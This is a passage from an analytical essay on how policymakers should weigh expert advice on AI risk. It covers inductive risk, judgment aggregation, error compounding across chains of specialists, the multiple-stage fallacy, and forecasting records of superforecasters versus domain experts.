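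The slogan "facts from experts, values from officials" describes the arbiter's role better than the broker's. Pielke thinks arbiters are most useful when people share aims and the science is fairly certain, which is not the case for catastrophic risks from AI.

The division of labour also assumes that experts can answer the factual questions. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, disputed this in his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*. He used "trans-science" for questions that people can ask in scientific terms but cannot answer scientifically. One example was whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, which would take about eight billion mice to test directly. Another was the probability of a severe reactor accident, because such accidents are so rare that nobody could observe enough reactors for long enough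 to measure their frequency.

Testers can check whether today's AI systems can copy themselves onto another computer, but experiments probably can't settle the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say what their science can't answer. A and B could do so by telling the senator that no experiment available before the vote would reconcile their estimates of 80% and 20%. She would still need a figure, and she has no special authority on the danger either.

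The argument from inductive risk goes further, because it applies even to questions that experts can study. The philosopher Richard Rudner made it in his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want far more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

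Suppose a tester has to report either "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and that missing a real danger is k times as bad as a false alarm. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, she should report danger when its probability is above

1 / (1 + k).

The threshold for answering "yes" is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Two testers who both put the chance at 30% could therefore send the senator opposite answers, so the "yes" and "no" entries in her table may already reflect her advisers' values.

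The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities and can let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. That would help a good deal here, because both testers would report 30% and the senator could choose her own threshold. But Rudner had anticipated the reply. To report 30%, the tester must decide that the evidence is good enough for that figure.

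Heather Douglas strengthened the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices made long before the final report. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a poison may count more borderline cases as tumours. AI testers face similar choices when they decide how many attempts a system gets, or whether to count an attack that failed at the last step.

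Douglas thinks values can properly affect how much evidence someone demands, but should never count as evidence themselves. Congress could make some of these value judgments itself by telling testers how to weigh misses against false alarms. It couldn't do so for every borderline case, and the Senate's testing bill sets no pass mark, so the officials who run the programme would have to decide what counts as a dangerous result.

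### What each way out costs

Deciding premise by premise gives the senator reasons she can defend in public, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of premises. Suppose her staff merge the first two into one question, whether dangerous systems will be in wide use before safeguards exist. The technical adviser says yes, but the other two each deny a different half of it and say no. The majority now says no, and the bill fails although nobody has changed their mind. List and Pettit note that no propositions are naturally the premises, and that people often disagree about which ones to treat as premises.

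Voting on premises also tempts the advisers to lie. The technical adviser opposes the bill because he thinks it can't pass. If he knows how the others will vote, he can defeat it by denying that danger is near, even though that is where the senator most needs his honest opinion.

The senator could demand a larger majority for each premise. Nehring shows that if a bill needs several premises to be true, the senator can avoid overruling a unanimous no by accepting a premise only when more than a certain share of advisers do. With three premises the share is two-thirds, so if there are three advisers, all of them must agree. Any one adviser could then block the bill by doubting a premise outside their field. The remedy also fails for more complicated bills. If the senator's rule were to act when at least three of five warning signs are present, every method that decides each sign separately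 would sometimes overrule all the advisers, unless it let one person decide everything.

Other rules protect unanimity by not deciding each premise separately, but they have odd effects. In Nehring's example, a seven-judge panel reverses its finding on whether the defendant was negligent after two judges change their minds about whether he had a duty to take care, even though none of the seven has changed their view on negligence.

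The senator could instead disregard unanimity when the reasons behind it conflict. Mongin (2008) attributes a result like List and Pettit's to the unanimity condition and compares that result to spurious unanimity. This reply fits the case of A and B, but it only removes their agreement as a reason to support the bill. The senator still has to estimate the danger and choose her values. If legislatures applied the reply strictly, they would also lose many ordinary compromises in which people back the same law for different reasons. And officials who dislike the experts' verdict would have an excuse to search for differences in the experts' reasoning, which they can nearly always find.

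Nehring thinks the case for respecting unanimous agreement is strong when the people who agree have a personal stake in the outcome, and weak when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. By that standard, the senator has more justification for overruling her advisers than for overruling the public, because the public would bear most of the consequences.

The easiest remedy is to publish the reasons with the verdict. The senator would get the whole table instead of "three to nil against", and the separate probabilities and values of A and B instead of two votes in favour. She could then see which objections came from outside an adviser's field, and which agreements would end if the advisers discussed their reasons. But publishing the reasons takes time, and some of the evidence may be classified or belong to a company. Advisers who must state their values openly may also prefer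 to disguise them as facts. The senator could no longer defend her decision by pointing to a unanimous panel, since anyone who reads the table can ask why she sided with A rather than B.

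## When a chain of specialists becomes less reliable than one generalist

Imagine that four specialists work on the testing bill in turn, and each takes the previous answer as given. A researcher judges whether a dangerous capability is near, an industry analyst whether firms will deploy it widely, a legislative adviser whether Congress will act first, and a security specialist whether serious harm would follow. If each is right 90% of the time, the chance that all four are right is

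0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%.

A generalist who gets the whole question right 70% of the time would do better than the chain, even though each specialist is far more reliable on their own step.

The 66% figure is based on the assumptions that the specialists' errors are independent, that nobody catches an earlier mistake, and that one mistake ruins the answer. If a reviewer at the end found and corrected half of the faulty results, the figure would rise to 83%. If instead the four specialists always made their mistakes on the same cases, it would be 90%.

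### Errors in a product

The yes-or-no model treats a slight error and a huge one alike. Policy estimates are usually numbers, and the joint forecast for the testing bill was the product of four such estimates. Multiplying estimates compounds their percentage errors, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

A better model (my own illustration, with invented numbers) has n specialists who each supply one factor. Each factor has a random error with variance s² on the natural-log scale. Each handover, including the last one to the senator, adds a constant bias b in the same direction. If the random errors are independent, the mean squared error of the final estimate is

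n × s² + (n × b)².

Take n = 4, s = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A typical specialist is then off by a factor of about 1.35, and each handover inflates the estimate by about 10%. The result is

4 × 0.09 + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

The square root is about 0.72, so a generalist with a standard error below that does better. On the ordinary scale, 0.72 is a factor of about two. If the true risk were 2.8%, the chain's answers would centre on 4.2%, and about two-thirds of them would lie between 2.3% and 7.6%. (The model suits small probabilities best, since nobody can overestimate a 90% chance by a third.)

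Random errors partly cancel, but biases in the same direction don't. Doubling the chain to eight steps doubles the random part to 0.72 and quadruples the bias part to 0.64.

Correlated errors also stop cancelling. If the correlation between any two specialists' errors is r, the random part becomes

n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If the specialists' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, their combined variance rises from 0.36 to 0.90 and the total variance from 0.52 to 1.06, which makes the typical error a factor of 2.8. Their errors could easily be correlated if all four expect AI to progress faster than it does. Correlation improved the yes-or-no figure because a second mistake did no further harm once the first had made the answer wrong, but here a second overestimate multiplies the first.

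A generalist usually has to judge the same four steps as the specialists, even though she doesn't show them. If her errors on the steps were independent, she would match the original chain's standard error of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.36 on each step, only slightly worse than the specialists' 0.3. Her errors are probably more correlated than theirs, because one person's outlook affects all four judgements. With a correlation of 0.5, she would need 0.23 on each step, which means knowing every subject better than its specialist. Avoiding the handovers is therefore a fairly small advantage by itself. She gains more if she can skip some of the steps because she has evidence about the whole outcome, such as how often earlier technologies with similar warnings went on to cause serious harm.

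### What goes wrong at handovers

When specialists pass an estimate along, the uncertainty is probably what gets lost most often. Suppose a researcher thinks a dangerous capability will arrive in one to nine years, with every date equally likely. An analyst writes this down as "five years". Safeguards take three years to build, so an adviser concludes that there is time. But the researcher's range implies a 25% chance that the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready.

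American intelligence agencies made this kind of error before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticised assessments that built on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainties forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The committee called this "layering" and found it in "a few significant instances", as quoted on the website OnTheIssues. The public version of the estimate made the problem worse by turning the classified version's hedged judgements into blunt assertions and leaving out dissent from some of the government's best-informed experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Besides layering, the committee blamed groupthink and a lack of human sources inside Iraq.

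People can also mistake a conditional estimate for an unconditional one. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate a 30% chance that war derails progress towards transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less). That estimate is conditional on the technical steps succeeding, and they think this success would make war more likely because rival powers would fear for their economies and armies. A defence planner who used the 30% in a general forecast of war would be misusing it.

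The bias in the model could come from safety margins. If four specialists in the chain each raise their estimate by 25% to be careful, the final figure is 2.4 times what it should be. Each margin is defensible by itself, and the specialists may not know that the others have added one. The senator's threshold for backing the bill already reflects how bad a disaster would be, so margins inside the estimate count the same caution twice. It is better for specialists to report their best estimates and leave any margin to her.

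Finally, words can change meaning as they pass between specialists. A researcher may call a system "capable" of an attack because it succeeded once in a hundred attempts, and an industry analyst may take the word to mean that a customer could rely on it. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that a group of superforecasters put the chance of "APS" systems (roughly, systems that plan, understand their situation and have advanced abilities) by 2070 at 80%, and the chance of AGI by the same year at 40%. Carlsmith notes that the figures are technically compatible, because the definitions differ, but doubts that the difference justifies so large a gap. One forecaster gave two answers to the same question because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. If one specialist supplied the APS figure and the next took it for the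 AGI figure, that mistake alone would introduce a factor-of-two error, about as large as the typical error of the whole chain in the model.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a question into many stages can make the final probability too low, even when one person estimates every stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his three explanations. First, people don't make each stage's probability conditional on the earlier stages having happened, or they try to but adjust too little. Second, they forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, six stages at 50% each give a combined chance of less than 2%.

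One of Yudkowsky's examples is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which divided the campaign into stages. Someone who only imagines Trump winning the first four stages learns less about his strength than someone who watches him win them, and so gives him too low a chance of winning the fifth.

Yudkowsky's other example is jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. In reply, jefftk says he did use conditional probabilities and saw no other route worth counting. He accepts that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough. But he defends the method because it makes people think through the steps, and because businesses use it with some success to predict how many website visitors will become customers. He also points out that two examples can't show whether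 staged estimates are usually too low. Predicting customer numbers is much easier than forecasting AI, since a business can measure each stage thousands of times.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%. The judges of the essay contest they had entered gave roughly 10% to 45% for a similar event. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that their steps are general enough to cover the alternatives and that several of their conditional estimates differ greatly from their unconditional ones. For example, they assume that chip factories would be built much faster in a world on its way to AGI.

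Most of the reduction to 0.4% comes from the first five of the ten stages, on technology and production, which alone bring the chance down to 1.1%. The other five are about avoiding derailment by regulation, deliberate delay by the AI systems themselves, war, pandemics or economic depression. A motivated sceptic could be accused of padding the list with these, but they only lower the chance from 1.1% to 0.4%. A critic should start with the lowest single estimate, which is 16% for getting running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker.

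Carlsmith's superforecasters judged six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but their median for the overall probability was 1%. The gap could come from the multiple-stage fallacy. It could also come from multiplying medians, which can produce a gap even if no forecaster made a mistake. For example, if three forecasters give two premises 10% and 80%, 80% and 10%, and 10% and 10%, the product of the medians is 1%, while the median of their products is 8%.

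The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternatives can mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who names ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5% gets a 40% chance of at least one. If each route really deserved 1%, the total chance would be under 10%. It helps to ask forecasters for a direct overall estimate as well as one for each stage, as Carlsmith's survey did, and to ask them to explain any large gap.

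### Several specialists for each step

Replacing the chain with a generalist isn't the only remedy. If three independent specialists judge each step, each is right 90% of the time and the majority decides, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The four-step figure becomes

0.972 × 0.972 × 0.972 × 0.972 = 89%,

up from 66%. To do better, a generalist would have to be right about nine times in ten on the whole question.

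The same applies to numerical estimates. Averaging three independent estimates of each factor (on the log scale) cuts the random variance to a third but does not reduce the handover bias, since all three people may add the same margin.

| Four-step arrangement | Mean squared error | Typical error, as a factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One specialist per step | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| One specialist per step, no handover bias | 0.36 | 1.8 |
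| Three specialists per step | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| Three specialists per step, no handover bias | 0.12 | 1.4 |

With these numbers, hiring eight more specialists helps more than making handovers perfect. In an eight-step chain, the order reverses, with 0.88 for the extra specialists and 0.72 for the perfect handovers.

Extra specialists help much less if they copy one another. If all three at each step follow the same source half of the time, the four-step figure falls from 89% to 77%. Extra specialists also help little when each is right only 60% of the time. Having three per step instead of one then raises the four-step figure from 13% to 18%.

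In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement counts as extra evidence only if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a senator starts at 50% on whether a system is dangerous. A tester who would report danger 80% of the time if it exists, and 20% of the time if it doesn't, reports danger, which moves her to 80%. If an independent second tester with the same record also reports danger, she moves to 94%. But if the second tester would repeat the first one's finding 90% of the time whether it was true or false, she should stay at 80%. Goldman thinks novices shouldn't assume independence by default, because people in one field have commonly learned from the same third parties.

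The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Agreement could still be informative because of how people choose whom to follow. For example, if many competent researchers decide to rely on one laboratory after looking at its methods, their decision is evidence about the laboratory, though weaker evidence than if each of them had repeated the tests.

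A chain works best when the specialists know far more about their steps than an outsider could and pass on quantities that everyone defines the same way. More specialists are worth adding where independent ones exist and each is right much more often than not. One generalist is preferable when the specialists have little advantage, as may be true of forecasts about what governments will do, or when there is good evidence about the outcome as a whole. For the testing bill, I would have specialists supply conditional estimates with ranges, and one generalist check the definitions and multiply the estimates. This keeps the specialists' knowledge and removes most of the handovers.

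### What a novice can check

The senator still has to decide whom to believe when a developer's researcher says a system is safe and an outside tester says it isn't. Goldman calls this the novice's problem with two experts. The senator can't use her own opinion of the science, because she either has none or has good reason not to trust it. Goldman thinks a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have her own reasons for thinking they are good. He therefore thinks the philosopher John Hardwig went too far in concluding that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind.

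A novice can look for reasons to trust one expert over another in the experts' arguments, in agreement from other experts, in credentials and other experts' ratings, in signs of bias, and in past records. The arguments are hard to use directly because only an expert can judge many of the premises. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a real but inconclusive sign of knowledge, and warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is.

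A non-expert can spot many handover errors. The senator can't tell whether the researcher ran the right tests, but she can see that he gave a range and the analyst used one number, or that two memos define "capable" differently. She can also ask each specialist which of their figures came from somebody else.

Interests are often easy to find out too. Goldman cites a 1999 review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This suggests that the senator should discount what a developer's staff say about their own system. Goldman adds that a whole research community can exaggerate its findings to attract funding. A novice would find this harder to detect, and it could apply to people who study AI risk as much as to anyone.

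Past records may be the best evidence of a specialist's reliability, because people can check predictions they couldn't have made themselves, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* tries this kind of check in AI. It accepts that Yudkowsky may have thought about the subject more than anyone, but argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The author later wrote that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A few bad predictions show that someone's confidence should be discounted, but they don't show by how much.

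Some deference makes sense because nobody can study every question that affects a decision, but it also spreads a single person's mistakes and makes one opinion look like many. Carlsmith deferred only partly to the superforecasters, whose 1% was well below his own earlier estimate of 5%. He lowered his estimate only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much and their record on such distant questions was less proven. He would have raised his estimate if they had given a higher number, so to be consistent, he had to lower it at least a little when they gave a lower one.

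Carlsmith was least willing to defer to the superforecasters on the last of the six premises, that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently took power from nearly all humans. They gave this a probability of 40%, and he gave it 95%. He regards it as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record gives someone no special authority.

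## How generalists and specialists have performed as forecasters

Whether a senator should ask a generalist or a specialist about the testing bill depends partly on which has forecast better in the past. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting evidence on this in the 1980s. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed highly credentialed analysts disagreeing about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant.

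### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics to make forecasts, and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, more slowly or at about the same rate. The experts gave each answer a probability, and by 2003 they had given more than 80,000 probabilities.

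He scored experts on both calibration, which is whether their 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, and discrimination, which is whether they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If a third of coups succeed, an expert who gives every coup a one-in-three chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the coups that will succeed from those that will fail.

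On average, the experts were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and they were less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They were more accurate than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields.

Style of thinking made more difference. Borrowing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big theory "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes had better scores. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because knowing more helped them find reasons their theory still applied.

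The foxes who out-forecast the hedgehogs in Tetlock's research were experts too, so the result is not the victory for generalists that people often take it to be. Foxes can be specialists, such as machine-learning researchers, and a columnist who writes about everything can be a hedgehog. Hedgehogs can also reasonably argue that they predict more dramatic changes and so foresee some that foxes miss, though they raise many false alarms as well. A senator who thinks a missed disaster is much worse than a false alarm might accept that trade-off. When Tetlock tried scoring rules that were more lenient about false alarms, the foxes' lead shrank but did not disappear.

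### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

The IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the five research teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions about world events, mostly less than a year ahead. IARPA used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

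(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. (Some versions double these numbers.)

The project did so well that IARPA dropped the other university teams after two years. It gave volunteers a short training in probability, put some of them in teams, gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had been lucky. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the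 best human forecasters*.

Pooling forecasts helped both superforecasters and regular forecasters. In figures cited in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' pooled forecasts had a Brier score about a quarter lower (lower is better) than regular forecasters' pooled forecasts. The paper also warns that superforecasters are a tiny share of people who already liked forecasting, and that tournament questions are much tidier than real decisions. For example, "Will the Senate vote on this bill by 1 June?" would make a good tournament question, but "Is this bill a good idea?" would not.

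The evidence only partly supports the best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The claim comes from a 2013 *Washington Post* column. In an unpublished paper on the intelligence community's prediction market, Goldstein and colleagues (2015) compared the Good Judgment Project's best pooling algorithm with that market, where analysts traded on the same questions. The algorithm was more accurate by roughly that margin, but the two groups' forecasts were also pooled differently. When the project's own volunteers used a prediction market, they did only about as well as the analysts.

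In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that much of the superforecasters' 30% lead over intelligence analysts probably came from the algorithm used to pool their forecasts. They found little good evidence that top generalists usually beat specialists. A fair test would give groups of superforecasters and analysts the same questions and pool their forecasts in the same way. Still, it is impressive that volunteers relying on public news matched analysts who could read classified reports.

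Specialists clearly outperformed the public in one comparison from the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to forecast four numbers describing the pandemic's toll by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) reports that the experts were more accurate, even than the most numerate quarter of the public. But the experts were far too confident. They gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number, which should have made about three of the four correct, but on average only 1.8 were. The results suggest that knowing about epidemics helped more than being good with numbers, but the study included no superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether that knowledge helps more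 than forecasting skill.

### The first scores on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

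The first accuracy results came out in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had put on four AI results that came true. MATH consists of contest problems, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
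| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four results are. If each group is treated as a single forecaster, the experts' probability for each result was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters', and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But faster progress makes all four more likely, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Counted as one, they favour the experts' view by about 3 to 1, which should move people towards it but doesn't settle much.

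Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The experts' advantage on AI disappeared in the overall results partly because they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their success with AI could therefore come from a general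 optimism about technology.

Participants beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin. But individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two crude algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. The gain from taking the median was over five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so a committee would probably benefit more from combining several people's forecasts than from choosing forecasters from the right profession.

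An older set of forecasts had similar errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the 69 that had resolved and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the error was small enough to be due to chance. Raising every AI forecast because the benchmark forecasts were too low would therefore have made some of them worse.

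### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's large panel of experts has also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

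The forecast was less wrong than it looks. A reader commented under the post that the set had 15 problems, so 33% means five. The four leading models had each solved one, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number solved by at least one AI system from three to five. It still reached the level forecast for 2030 nearly five years early.

LEAP's eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026, asked about METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These forecasts may be difficult to score. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If systems improve quickly, the forecasters who expected this could be right, but no one may be able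 to measure how accurate their forecasts were.

It is also too early to judge LEAP's overall accuracy from the forecasts that AI has already exceeded. A forecast that AI will score 14% is proved too low as soon as a system scores 33%, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the deadline. Counting errors before the deadline will therefore turn up mostly underestimates, even if half of the forecasts turn out to be too high.

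*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two views among forecasting specialists about what the repeated misses mean. One is that AI capabilities rise together, so the misses since 2022 amount to one large error of a kind that even good forecasters sometimes make. The other is that forecasters' best habit, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting slightly, may work badly in AI, where "hedgehogs" (people who reason from one big idea, in this case that more computing power makes better systems) have often done better.

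The second view becomes more plausible as the misses continue, because forecasters who know about the earlier misses have had time to correct for them. But it would be risky to assume that the people who were most optimistic about AI capability should be trusted on everything else.

### Whether technologists are experts on what AI does to society

In a 2023 column on the Mercatus Center's website, *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who build AI are not the real experts on its wider effects. He opens by comparing them with the public-health experts who dominated decisions during Covid-19. He blames America's response for keeping schools closed too long and doing needless economic damage, and quotes Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser in the pandemic, saying "I'm not an economist". The Covid forecasts fit this argument rather well.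 The specialists were better at predicting the disease, and Cowen mainly objects to how officials weighed it against everything else.

In *Who are the real AI experts?*, excerpted on Marginal Revolution, Cowen points out that national security specialists study how destructive acts spread through society, and that few of them had resigned to warn the world about AI. This is weak evidence, since people rarely resign over a danger outside their own job. His argument about starting assumptions is stronger. Cowen assumes that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intelligence matters less in human affairs than AI researchers think, and says that many critics of AI assume the opposite. Training neural networks does not give anyone special knowledge of which assumptions are right.

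In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist and policy researcher, made a similar case against leaving AI policy to technologists. He counted only four people with nontechnical backgrounds on the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, alongside 22 technologists, academic computer scientists and Silicon Valley executives. His main example is the National AI Research Resource Task Force, set up to study whether the government should offer researchers shared computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The worry behind the project was that high costs might keep newcomers out of AI, which is a question for economists. Two paragraphs of the task force's 104-page report covered that problem, and most of the rest covered how to design the service. Mittelsteadt says market research suggests that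 computing costs are usually not much of a barrier.

The example shows how a group's training can affect which questions it asks. But Congress set up the task force to study creating the resource, so any group might have written a report full of design details. An economist might also have found that the costs were a serious barrier. Neither Cowen nor Mittelsteadt compares anyone's forecasts with what happened, so their arguments don't show that economists or historians predict AI's social effects better than technologists do.

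Technical knowledge can matter even for a social forecast. An economist who understands how AI assistants affect wages may still misjudge wages in 2035 by assuming that AI will remain an assistant.

Some AI specialists make the opposite complaint, that superforecasters know too little about AI to be worth listening to. In a 2026 online exchange, one critic argued that superforecasters' views on AI risk should hardly change anybody's mind. The critic would defer to someone with a good record in the exact field, someone from a field such as mathematics where it is easy to check who is right, or someone whose arguments keep proving correct. According to the critic, superforecasters fail all three tests because they have repeatedly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks, becoming a superforecaster requires far less than becoming a mathematician, and their argument is often just that new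 technologies have rarely caused extinction.

One respondent replied that AI risk involves regulation, adoption and capability all at once, and that nobody has a proven record on the three together. The respondent accepted the benchmark misses as real evidence but asked how much they should count, since forecasting test scores is a small part of forecasting what AI will do to the world. The rough calculation above suggests between 3 and 65 to 1 on the pace of capability, and much less on anything else. The respondent also thought it circular to dismiss superforecasters for making poor arguments when the critic uses their own view of AI to judge which arguments are poor. The critic denied this, saying that judging someone's arguments is a normal way to decide how far to trust them. Both have a point. A person who has studied the subject can use that test, but a senator who hasn't would only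 be choosing between two people's opinions of each other's arguments.

### Rare and distant events

The forecasts that matter most for the testing bill are about disasters that have not happened and may be decades away. Accuracy on short-run questions would help in judging these forecasts if more accurate forecasters tended to hold particular views about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest link, but nobody can yet use these scores to say whether the pessimists or the optimists are better forecasters.

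There are good reasons to expect forecasting skill to fade over longer horizons. In Tetlock's original study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which is one reason the no-change algorithm did so well. A forecaster who always predicts no change will score well in most years but miss the rare changes that matter most. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome.

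Scores also do little to show who forecasts rare events better, even when the events are near. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one forecaster puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Fifty years then pass without one. The first forecaster's estimate gave that a probability of 0.99^50, or about 61%, and the second's gave it 0.999^50, or about 95%. The evidence therefore favours the second by less than 1.6 to 1, although their estimates differ tenfold. A senator who had thought them equally likely to be right should now give the second about a 61% chance.

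A disaster would be much more informative, but by then the harm would be done. One answer would also be much more informative than the other on a lower-stakes question from the tournament, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

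None of these groups has a scored record that covers AI capability, adoption and legislation together. The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about geopolitics. The tournament's resolved questions included some on AI benchmarks but none on AI laws, and the Metaculus set covered benchmarks, computing, publications and economics. Combining the best forecasters from each group would not show how well they judge the connections between these areas, such as how an AI incident would change votes in Congress.

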